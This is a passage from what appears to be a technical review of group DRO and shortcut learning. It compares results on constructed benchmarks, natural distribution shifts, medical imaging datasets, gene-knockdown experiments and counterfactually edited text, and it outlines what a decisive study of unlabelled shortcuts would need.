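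A further comparison shows how unreliable the choice of settings had become. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels from a tool that clusters images by the regions a network relies on. On the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, the tool put 30 images into one of the rare groups, but only 6 belonged there. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels, compared with 4.8% with the correct ones. Worse labels should not raise accuracy this much, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to having only two validation images per rare group.

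The tool also found unintended shortcuts in the datasets, besides the deliberate ones. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric dataset all of these belonged to the same class. On CelebA Blond, the tool often grouped photographs by background colour instead of gender, and Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour was correlated with hair colour in their sample. They had no labels for the black bars or the background colour, so they could not measure how much the networks used these features.

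### How severe the test is

Some benchmarks test a model on an environment held out from training, rather than on groups defined by label and shortcut. The result depends on which environment the researchers chose. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, replaced the fixed test environment with a search for the worst plausible one. On Coloured MNIST, they let the rule that assigns colours to labels change in any way and kept everything else as in training. They trained a generative model to produce images for any label and colour, then searched for the colour rule under which a given classifier does worst.

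For a fixed classifier, this amounts to choosing the most misleading colour for each label. If $e(y,c)$ is the classifier's error rate on images with label $y$ and colour $c$, the worst-case error is

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_c e(y,c).$$

The error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM, compared with 50% for random guessing and 25% for a network trained on grey images. Group DRO used the two training environments as its groups and, as in the earlier calculation, no mixture of them makes colour useless.

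Jalaldoust and colleagues stress that these errors are much larger than those in published benchmarks. In the usual test environment, colour already disagrees with the label 90% of the time, and the search can raise this to 100% at most. By the formula, that adds at most ten percentage points to the error of a classifier that errs more when colour disagrees. Any further difference must have another cause, such as different training or averaging over easier environments.

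On this dataset, average accuracy can hide failure in one environment. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), the baseline methods were accurate in the two environments where colour usually agrees with the label and failed in the one where it usually disagrees. Adding another environment where colour usually agrees with the label left the worst score far below the median, but adding a second environment with reversed colours brought the two scores much closer. The methods looked more robust because the new environment contained the exceptions to the colour pattern that they needed.

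The formula also shows that worst-group accuracy is a strict test for a labelled shortcut. The worst-case error is the average, across labels, of the error on each label's worst colour, so it can't exceed the error of the worst single group. A benchmark that groups images by label and colour would have revealed the failure without any search. Neither measure covers changes in other features, and Jalaldoust and colleagues' search depends on the assumption that only the colour rule may change.

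Group DRO can succeed under that assumption. Jalaldoust and colleagues generated images from the worst colour rule, retrained the classifier with group DRO on all the generated datasets and repeated the search. Once the collection contained datasets with opposite colour rules, the worst-case error fell to about 25%, the lowest possible on this task.

Even a perfect worst-case score would not show that the model computes the causal mechanism behind the label (meaning C). In one simulation, ten variables cause the outcome, and the outcome influences another variable in the same way in all three environments. A classifier that uses the ten causes has an error of 20% in every environment, while one that uses only the effect has errors of 3%, 5% and 4%, so its worst-case error is about 5%. The search for the most robust classifier selected the one that uses the effect.

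### Why constructed data are still useful

Researchers who construct a dataset can know both the correct rule and which other features go along with the label, which they can rarely be certain of with real photographs. Coloured MNIST flips labels at random, so no classifier that uses only the digit's shape can have an error below 25%. A network that reaches 25% under every colour rule has learned the shape as well as possible. Bell and colleagues likewise needed artificial changes to backgrounds and birds to check that K measures what they intended.

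Some newer datasets are designed to combine this control with more natural images. Bell and colleagues cite two from 2023: SpuCo, which includes a more realistic dataset, and Spawrious, which allows fine control over the shortcut's strength. ERM proved surprisingly robust on SpuCo after enough tuning, as it did on DomainBed.

Squares gives the most direct view of what group DRO has learned, because only the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background matter. Delzer and Bender could generate an image for every combination and map the classifier's predictions. The correct rule is a vertical line on this map, separating dark squares from bright ones. Before correction, the network trained on the symmetric version had a nearly horizontal boundary, so it classified images by the brightness of the background and ignored the square.

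After group DRO, the boundary was irregular. The network classified about half of the rare images correctly but had become less accurate on some of the common ones. Although its worst-group accuracy had risen from 1.8% to 50.3%, it had still not learned to compare the square's brightness with a fixed threshold. On the asymmetric version, the boundary moved closer to the vertical line. In both cases group DRO started from a biased network and had only eight training images per rare group, but the map clearly shows the rule each network learned. Nobody can draw such a map for Waterbirds or CelebA, because nobody has a complete list of the features a network might use.

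## Results on data whose shifts nobody constructed

When test data come from a new hospital, camera or country, researchers usually don't know which shortcuts, if any, the training data contain. They can only measure a network's accuracy on the new data. Such tests are closer to the situation in which a developer would use group DRO, but their results are harder to interpret.

### Ten natural shifts in WILDS

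In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the shift between training and test data occurred naturally. They trained networks on each dataset with ERM and with group DRO, and chose the settings using validation data with a similar but separate shift. The table shows scores on the shifted test data, with standard deviations across training runs in brackets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What changes at test time | ERM | Group DRO |
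|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in a photograph | cameras | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in a tissue image | hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | batch of experiments | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | laboratory results for a molecule | type of molecular structure | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) |
| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads | countries | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) |
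| CivilComments | toxicity of an online comment | proportions of the groups | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) |
| FMoW | land use in a satellite image | years, proportions of regions | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) |
| PovertyMap | wealth of an area seen by satellite | countries | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) |
| Amazon | star rating of a review | reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |
| Py150 | next token in a program | code repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) |

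The scores are percentages, except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations. The scores for CivilComments, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon describe the groups or reviewers on which the model does badly, not the average. The iWildCam score gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

Group DRO scored lower than ERM on nine of the ten datasets. On the tumour images and product reviews, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On the wildlife photographs, cell images, molecules and code, the difference was several times the variation between runs, so group DRO did perform worse on those datasets.

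The shifts themselves reduce accuracy substantially. On the satellite images, a network trained partly on images from the test period reached 48.6% accuracy in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for one trained only on earlier years. The lower accuracy on later images is therefore not due only to their being harder to classify. But Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which ERM lost accuracy, and they left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as a change of users in Yelp reviews. WILDS therefore tests group DRO on harmful natural shifts but doesn't measure how common such shifts are.

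### Why only the comments data improved

In CivilComments, each group is defined by a comment's label and whether it mentions an identity, so group DRO can increase the weight on harmless comments that mention one. The test data lie within the uncertainty set because they contain the same groups as the training data.

The other nine datasets all involve new sources or later years, and their groups are mostly sources, such as hospitals. Reweighting the groups therefore cannot remove a shortcut that works in every training hospital, just as it could not in the regression example with two environments.

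Some of these datasets may not contain a shortcut like the one in Waterbirds. Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in the tumour data, so the colour of a slide's stain should be a weak predictor of whether it shows a tumour. A network may fail at a new hospital only because the stain differs from those in its training data. In the cell images, each training batch contains one image of every treatment, so reweighting the batches does not change how often each label appears. The batches differ in technical conditions such as temperature and humidity, and a mixture of old batches does not reproduce the conditions of a new one.

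A comparison on tissue images from the same source supports this explanation. Delzer and Bender gave two versions of Camelyon17 a deliberate colour shortcut and formed groups from colour and label. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by more than 30 points on both. Koh and colleagues found no gain from group DRO when they used hospitals as the groups and inserted no shortcut.

The satellite images are an intermediate case. Only about 2% of the training images come from Africa, so group DRO could in principle help by giving that region more weight. But the region is not a shortcut that the network should learn to ignore, because a school may look different in Africa and in Europe. Reweighting regions also cannot supply training images from the later years in which the test images were taken.

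Even on CivilComments, most of group DRO's gain may come from sampling. Koh and colleagues also tested IRM and CORAL, a method that makes the distribution of internal features similar across domains. Both raised worst-group accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 14 for group DRO. Koh and colleagues attribute the IRM and CORAL gains to their implementation, which sampled the minority domain more often. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that upweighting did at least as well as group DRO on this dataset.

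### Image styles and wildlife cameras in DomainBed

The DomainBed results agree with those from WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each dataset's environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, as the groups, and tested on an environment absent from training. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy across the seven datasets and group DRO averaged 65.5%.

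Most of that gap comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. DomainNet contains images in very different styles, including rough sketches, and group DRO may have put too much weight on the hardest style. On the other six datasets, the two methods were within 1.6 points of each other. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, ERM scored 47.2% and group DRO 47.0%.

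The result depends somewhat on how researchers choose the settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using images from the test environment, group DRO was about half a point ahead of ERM on average over those six datasets, mostly because of Coloured MNIST. On the wildlife photographs, it led by 0.4 points. A developer would have no labelled images from the new environment, so this comparison shows only that poor tuning does not explain the lack of gain.

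ERM's strong performance in DomainBed came partly from data augmentation. On every dataset except the handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped and flipped the images, changed their colours and converted some to greyscale. They describe augmentation as "feature removal". A network that sees the same animal in several colours, always with the same label, gains little by relying on colour. Like group DRO, augmentation requires the developer to know which feature should not matter, but it doesn't need group labels.

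Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted whether these were the right datasets, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect labelled cartoons rather than rely on a network trained on photographs. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### Objects in unusual settings

NOOCH resembles Waterbirds more than WILDS and DomainBed do, but its photographs are natural. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) builds it from COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined both objects and surroundings. The task is to decide whether an object, such as a cow, is present.

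They found typical surroundings automatically. For an object $Y$ and a possible context $C$, they calculated

$$A(C,Y) = \mathbb{E}[\text{area}(C) - \text{area}(Y) \mid Y \text{ is present}],$$

where the areas are shares of the image. If $A(C,Y)$ exceeds 0.05, $C$ counts as a context cue for $Y$. Grass is a cue for cows because it often appears with them and takes up more of the picture. An image is a hard positive if it shows the object without its usual cues, such as cows on pavement. It is a hard negative if it shows a cue without the object, such as an empty field.

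Madras and Zemel also defined context more broadly, using captions. Under this definition, a photograph of a giraffe with cows in the background is a hard positive for cows even if it shows plenty of grass, because the whole scene is unlike the usual pictures of cows.

From 171 objects, they chose the 12 for which ERM's loss rose most on hard examples defined by cues. They then trained group DRO with four groups, one for each combination of label and the object's strongest cue. The table shows how often a network ranked a hard image with the object above a hard image without it. On Waterbirds, the hard images show birds against the wrong background.

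| Hard examples | ERM | Reweighting by group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.929 |
| NOOCH, defined by cues | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| NOOCH, defined by captions | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.849 |

Group DRO beat ERM on 11 of the 12 objects under the first definition and on 10 under the second, so it can help with natural images if each group combines a label with a relevant feature. But its average gain on Waterbirds was about five times its gain on NOOCH under the first definition and ten times its gain under the second. Madras and Zemel suggest that partly artificial datasets such as Waterbirds may overstate the benefit of methods that use groups.

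Part of the reason is that ERM left less to correct. A network that relied only on context would rank the hard negatives above the hard positives and score well below 0.5. ERM scored 0.865, so it already recognised the objects fairly well without their usual surroundings, even though Madras and Zemel had selected objects that gave it trouble.

The second definition of context also partly tests whether the benefit extends beyond the labelled cue. It does, but only half of the gain remains. On the photograph with the giraffe, ERM did better than group DRO, which was rewarded less in training for performing well on images where cows and grass appear together. Across the benchmark, methods that did better on hard examples tended to do worse on easy ones.

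Simple reweighting by group did about as well as group DRO on both versions of NOOCH, although it did much worse on Waterbirds. On natural images, therefore, the group labels helped more than the way group DRO adjusts its weights.

### The chest drain in CXR-14

The chest X-ray dataset CXR-14 contains a shortcut that nobody inserted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by placing a drain in the chest, and many of the images labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain already in place. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that networks did much worse on patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis.

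An average score can hide this failure. In one standard validation set, 300 of the 504 images with a collapsed lung show a drain. Suppose a network detects every drain but cannot recognise a collapsed lung. It ranks collapsed-lung patients with a drain above healthy patients every time, and those without a drain half the time. Its overall score is $0.595 \times 1 + 0.405 \times 0.5 \approx 0.80$, although it is useless for patients who have not yet been treated.

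Izmailov and colleagues could not run group DRO on these data because the training images have no labels for drains. Only validation and test images of patients with a collapsed lung have such labels. Labelling the training images would take an expert's time, as would labelling most medical shortcuts.

Even with complete labels, the data would have no group of healthy patients with a drain. The three known groups are healthy patients without a drain, sick patients without a drain and sick patients with one. Group DRO could increase the weight on sick patients without a drain, which would push the network to use the lung's appearance when there is no drain. But a network that uses the lung's appearance only in that case, and otherwise predicts "collapsed lung", would do well in all three groups. It would fail on a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain, and worst-group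 accuracy over the three groups could not reveal that failure.

### Group DRO on medical images

CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, does have group labels, but for patients' race and gender rather than for shortcuts. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained group DRO with only one of these attributes known, then measured accuracy in groups defined by both. They also tested a simpler method that keeps a network's features and retrains its classifier with equal weight on each class, without using race or gender in training.

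| Method | Worst group, race known | Worst group, gender known | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 | 41.7 | 88.6 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| Classifier retrained on balanced classes | 71.1 | 71.2 | about 81 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points, one of its largest gains on natural data. But balancing the classes produced the same gain and the same drop in average accuracy, without changing the features. Both methods probably worked by making the network more likely to predict the rarer class. Bell and colleagues' comparison also fits this explanation, since resampling scored slightly higher than group DRO on CheXpert.

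Balancing the classes in training can change a diagnosis even when the network has the same information from the image. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and a network correctly estimates one patient's risk at 15%. Training on balanced classes multiplies the estimated odds of disease by nine, which raises the risk estimate to 61% and changes the diagnosis from negative to positive. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces differences between patient groups to the decision threshold that all patients share. A developer can reduce a gap that arises from this threshold without changing which features the network uses.

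Balancing classes does not always help. Gourabathina and colleagues also tested tabular records from patients with acute coronary syndrome in several countries, and intensive care records from the MIMIC-IV database. Without group labels, balanced resampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 86.1% on the first dataset and from 72.1% to 45.6% on the second.

They also proved that in any division of the population, there is at least one group where, if a developer leaves it out, either ERM is already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. This is because ERM has the lowest average loss, so a predictor that improves on it in one group must do worse in another. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm. On CheXpert, the intersecting groups gained a lot even though developers had labelled only one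 attribute.

Group DRO can also protect groups of patients but still miss rare diseases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) used it as a reference method on chest X-rays from the MIMIC database and found that it missed 88.8% of cases with rare findings. Lowering the decision threshold for those findings reduced the figure to 80.6%. The paper treats performance across patient groups and detection of rare findings as separate requirements.

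Small medical datasets create a further problem for the training algorithm. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes group weights that collapse onto a single hard group when they react too quickly. It adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. If the penalty is $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, the best weights are

$$q_g = \frac{e^{L_g/\tau}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\tau}}.$$

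For two groups with losses of 0.5 and 1, the unpenalised worst case puts all the weight on the second group. With $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so the network still learns from both. This makes training more stable but doesn't change which shortcuts the groups can expose.

The choice of groups can sometimes match a natural shift well. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. Hospitals may change which tests they order, and the uncertainty set contains every possible change in how common each combination is. It does not include changes in what the results mean, which could happen if doctors began ordering a test only for severe cases.

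### Whether natural shifts reward the causal relation

Group DRO's weak results in WILDS could show that it fails to learn the underlying relation only if a model that has learned the relation does better under natural shifts. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this assumption in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

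For each task, they used existing research to sort the features by their relation to the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they counted sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causes. Obesity and diet were "arguably causal", because they affect the risk of diabetes but diabetes can also affect them. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained about twenty algorithms, including group DRO, on different sets of features and tested them on a domain absent from training.

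Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy in every task, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new domains. They usually lost no more accuracy in the new domain than models restricted to causes. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM and REx did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them.

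The causal models were seriously handicapped because the datasets rarely record all the causes. Nastl and Hardt identified five clear causes among the 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the clear causes did little more than predict the more common label. The experiment therefore shows that the causes available in ordinary datasets are a poor basis for prediction, but not how a model based on the full causal mechanism would perform.

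Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks do not meet the assumptions of the causal theory. In the three datasets they examined, the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal often had the least stable relation to the outcome, as with place of birth and race in the income data. Many of the other features kept almost the same relation in the new domain, so there was little reason to discard them. Hidden causes that vary between places could explain both patterns.

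They illustrated the point with a simple simulation:

$$y = ax + s\,b \cdot r + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ the non-causal ones. The number $s$ is 1 in training and can change at test time. A model that uses both $x$ and $r$ does better than one that uses only $x$ if $s$ remains 1, but worse if $s$ becomes −1.

The equation also determines how far $s$ must fall before the causal model does better. Assume that $x$ and $r$ are independent, and let $B$ be the variance that $r$ contributes to $y$ in training. Apart from unavoidable noise, the model with both features has an error of $(1-s)^2B$, and the model with only the causal feature has an error of $s^2B$. The causal model therefore has the lower error only when $s$ is below one half, that is, when the non-causal relation has lost more than half its strength. A moderate natural shift may never weaken the relation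 that much. In the earlier regression example, group DRO similarly beat the causal predictor over a wide range around the training environments.

Another explanation, from Nastl and Hardt, is that the domains may be reweightings of one another, in which case the best classifier for one domain would also be best for the rest. This is correct if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. Suppose that 60% of people with certain features have the outcome, so the best prediction is that they will have it. If a new domain contains three times as many of those without the outcome, the share falls to one third and the best prediction reverses. Waterbirds has this kind of label-dependent shift, which is the kind group DRO can help with most. The tabular results suggest that label-dependent shifts were uncommon or mild in those 16 tasks.

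Sometimes the underlying relation itself differs between places. Nastl and Hardt mention smaller school classes, which improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of hospitals that use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. Two patients with identical lungs can then have different labels, so in general no feature of the image has the same relation to the label everywhere.

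Their method estimates how much such criteria vary instead of trying to find an invariant feature. The simplest version adds a random amount $\gamma_e$ for each hospital to the score that the network computes from the image, and predicts for a new hospital by averaging over the likely values of $\gamma_e$. The method was more accurate than ERM, IRM and a variant of REx on all four OGB-MolPCBA prediction tasks they tested, which had new molecular structures at test time. They did not test group DRO, but differences in hospitals' criteria would also limit what it could achieve, since even a perfect reading of the lungs would give the wrong label at some hospitals.

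### Code completion

Py150 is a language-modelling dataset in which a model predicts the next token of a program. The training data come from more than 5,300 code repositories, and the test data come from other repositories. The score counts only predictions of class and method names, which programmers most often want a tool to complete. Group DRO scored two points lower than ERM.

Koh and colleagues measured accuracy here, not which parts of the preceding code the model relied on. A model might complete a method name correctly based on what the program does, or because the name often follows a particular import statement, and accuracy does not distinguish between the two. The Llama experiment in *STaR-DRO* has the same limitation, since its validation losses measure how well the model predicts in each group but not which features it uses.

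### What gains and null results can mean

The null result on the tumour images has several possible explanations, and accuracy at the new hospital can't distinguish between them. There may have been no shortcut for group DRO to remove, because the classes were balanced. A shortcut may have worked in all the training hospitals, in which case hospitals were the wrong groups. The data may also have been too limited. There were only five hospitals, and results varied by six or seven points between runs, so a true gain of two or three points could easily have been missed.

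Gaps between groups can also appear by chance, for the same reason that worst-group accuracy is biased downwards. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* therefore compares the observed gap with 1,000 gaps simulated on the assumption that the groups perform equally.

An accuracy gap between groups in real data may have a different cause from the one the group labels suggest. Suppose a model is 90% accurate at one hospital and 70% accurate at another, with no difference between racial groups within either. If 80% of one group's patients attend the first hospital and 80% of the other group's attend the second, the model's accuracy will be 86% for the first group and 74% for the second. A developer who sees this gap might train the model using group DRO, with race defining the groups. Training would give more weight to the second group, and so to images from the second hospital,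 and accuracy there might well improve. The gap between the racial groups would then shrink, even though the model had never used race as a shortcut.

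## Tests by intervention and the design of a decisive study

An intervention changes one thing and holds everything else fixed, so any difference in the result must come from that change. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that group DRO and similar methods do not by themselves provide evidence of which cues a trained model uses.

### What interventions add to group accuracy

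With two versions of each input that differ only in the shortcut, researchers can test for B by measuring the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model gives two different answers:

$$F = P\big(f(X(z)) \neq f(X(z'))\big)$$

B requires $F$ to be zero. Suppose researchers paste 1,000 waterbirds first onto a lake and then onto a forest. The network recognises 800 of them on both backgrounds, 50 on neither, 75 only on the lake and 75 only in the forest. Its accuracy is 87.5% in both background groups, but changing the background changes its answer for 15% of the birds.

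With two classes, if the network classifies a share $a$ of the birds correctly only when they appear on the lake and a share $b$ only when they appear in the forest, the accuracy gap is $a - b$ and the flip rate is $a + b$. The flip rate can't be smaller than the gap, but it can be much larger.

A network that classifies every bird as a waterbird also has a flip rate of zero. Tests for C therefore also have to change the core feature, for example by replacing a gull with a woodpecker in front of the same lake, and check that the prediction changes. The woodpecker should be as large in the frame as the gull, or the network might be responding to size.

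For some predictions, researchers can intervene in the world instead of editing the input. For example, they can suppress a gene and measure how the outcome responds, which provides evidence about causes that doesn't depend on any predictive model. The same experiment also supplies test data in which correlations from the training data may no longer hold.

### Gene knockdowns as test environments

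Perturb-seq experiments do this on a large scale. Researchers use CRISPR to suppress ("knock down") one gene in each of many cells and measure how active the cell's other genes are. In *Causality-oriented robustness*, Shen and colleagues used one such dataset to predict the activity of EIF1, one of the ten most active genes, from the activity of the other nine. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments, each with a knockdown of one of the ten genes.

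The test data came from 50 further environments with knockdowns of genes outside the ten. Shen and colleagues chose the 50, out of hundreds, on which least squares fitted to the untreated cells performed worst. They also tested group DRO, which predicted less well than both DRIG and anchor regression whenever those two methods used any protection against shifts.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 to test their penalty based on synthetic environments, but left out group DRO. They varied the number of knockdown environments in the training data, drawing about 5,000 cells each time. The table shows the mean squared error in the worst of the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 draws.

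| Knockdown environments in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | Synthetic environments with DRIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Without any knockdowns in the training data, the penalty reduced the worst-case error by a third. DRIG needed five environments to outperform it. Every figure is a best case because Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the test environments. With untreated cells alone, the best penalty strength was at or near the top of the range they tried in every draw, but a developer without test data could not have known this. The choice of test environments also puts least squares at a disadvantage.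 Shen and colleagues found that stronger protection only raised the error in some of the other environments, which probably resembled the untreated cells.

These are real interventions, but they test robustness more than they test C. There is no agreed diagram of how the ten genes affect one another, so the fitted weights can't be checked against one. Shen and colleagues chose EIF1 as the outcome partly because knocking it down hardly changed the variance of the other genes, which suggests that it doesn't influence them. If so, none of the nine inputs is an effect of the outcome, and the task lacks the kind of shortcut that misled group DRO in the earlier regression example. Any unstable correlations would have to come from genes outside the ten. A linear model with nine inputs also can't memorise thousands of cells, so group DRO's poor result has little bearing on large regularised networks.

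### Edited and generated images

The closest existing test of group DRO on matched images is Alavi's experiment with backgrounds and watermarks. Alavi composed each picture from separate parts, so the same test birds could appear with every combination of background and watermark. Differences between the groups therefore can't be due to some groups having birds that are harder to classify. Worst-group accuracy was 85.6% for group DRO and 89.6% for last-layer retraining. Both were well above ERM but below the 98.2% that Alavi reached by randomising both shortcuts.

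Alavi reports accuracy for group DRO, not flip rates. If the group DRO network was right on 98% of the birds when both shortcuts matched the label, at least 12% of its answers must have depended on the shortcuts. However, Alavi used each network from the last training epoch, and early stopping might have helped group DRO.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) used interventions to find and remove shortcuts. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works in rounds.

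1. A generative model alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, either a person or another network, judges whether the image now really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

The generated images gave higher average accuracy over the groups than group DRO, one of the baselines, on all five datasets. The gap was 33 points on Squares, 23 on the smiling faces with a watermark, and five or six on the other three. The group DRO scores are identical to those in the later *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which has two of the same authors, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence about group DRO.

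The gains depend heavily on the teacher and the generator. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance. With two of three older generators, accuracy on Squares did not improve.

The altered images also give evidence of what a classifier uses. Before correction, the smallest change that altered the prediction was often to the background in Squares, the watermark in the smiling faces, or the make-up in the hair-colour task. After correction, it was to the square, the mouth or the hair. Bender and colleagues call the share of changes that the teacher accepts "feedback accuracy", and use it to choose between versions of their own classifier. Measuring it for a group DRO network would indicate whether the features that change the network's prediction also change the label.

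*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of B. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the view of the X-ray was linked to the diagnosis to varying degrees. They then generated a copy of each image that differed only in the view. The stronger the link in training, the more often the classifier gave a different answer for the copy, while the effect of random alterations to the same images stayed steady. They compared upsampling, ordinary augmentation and training on the generated copies as remedies, but did not include group DRO.

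### Counterfactually edited text

In studies of text, researchers have more often changed the core feature and left the rest alone. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A classifier that had learned sentiment should change its prediction when the label changes. The table shows the accuracy of models typical of 2019 on the original and rewritten reviews.

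| Training data | Linear classifier, original | Linear classifier, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The linear classifier did no better than chance on the rewritten reviews, because it relied partly on words such as "horror" and "romantic", which the crowdworkers had no reason to change. In a training set that includes both the original and rewritten reviews, "horror" appears equally often with each label, so the word is no longer correlated with the label. Training on both versions lowered accuracy on the original reviews by less than two points compared with training on the same number of unedited ones.

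Kaushik and colleagues also had crowdworkers edit sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on 69.0% of the original pairs. When workers rewrote the premise to make each of the other two labels correct in turn, its accuracy fell to 15.4%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

This figure follows from the design, because the classifier predicts the same label whatever the premise. If that label was correct for the original pair, it is wrong for both rewritten pairs, and otherwise it is correct for one of them. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs should therefore be $(1 - 0.69)/2 \approx 15.5\%$, almost exactly as measured. BERT's accuracy also fell, from 90.4% to 54.3%, although it received both sentences and was trained on 500,000 pairs.

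The experiment did not include group DRO. It measures whether a model uses both halves of the input, which group labels based on negation would miss, because a model could perform equally well on pairs with and without negation and still ignore one half.

### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

Language agents can also learn shortcuts for choosing actions, and these may not change the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and its reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, every factual question included an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index reference.

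They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the web-index tag raised the rate of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. The same tag raised it by only 1.4 points for an agent trained without cues, so nearly all of the effect came from training with cues. Accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it), so comparing group accuracies would not have revealed the shortcut.

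Three further experiments narrowed down the cause. Attaching cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems did not make the agent run much more code on factual questions. The agent had improved at the factual questions during training but not at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent links a cue to a tool only once it can use that tool well. When they attached the programming cues to the factual questions instead, unneeded searches rose by 3.5 points at most, so the meaning of the cue matters too. The effect also depended on how consistently a cue was paired with one type of question. For one cue, the effect appeared when at least 80% of the training questions with that cue were factual, and largely vanished at 70%. Each condition had a single training run, so the threshold is uncertain.

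Penalising tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches. The experiment did not include group DRO. With groups based on cue and question type, group DRO could not have been used when the cue was perfectly consistent, because two of the four groups would be empty. It could be used with a cue that is 80% or 90% consistent, but weighting the groups by final-answer reward would barely distinguish between them, because they differ so little in accuracy. Group DRO would need a loss that counts the unneeded searches.

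### The parts of a decisive study

None of these experiments measures how often a group DRO network changes its answer when only an unlabelled shortcut changes. A decisive study would start with natural inputs and a task whose correct rule is known independently of any network. The ovarian follicles that Bender and colleagues photographed are a good example, because biologists distinguish growing from primordial follicles by the layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell, not by size.

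The researchers would give the developers group labels for one shortcut, such as follicle size, and withhold labels for another, such as the scanner that produced the image. If every shortcut had a label, the study could only confirm that group DRO removes labelled shortcuts. The unlabelled shortcut has to predict the class within every labelled group. Otherwise, group DRO might reduce the model's reliance on it by accident, as it did for gender when given labels for lipstick.

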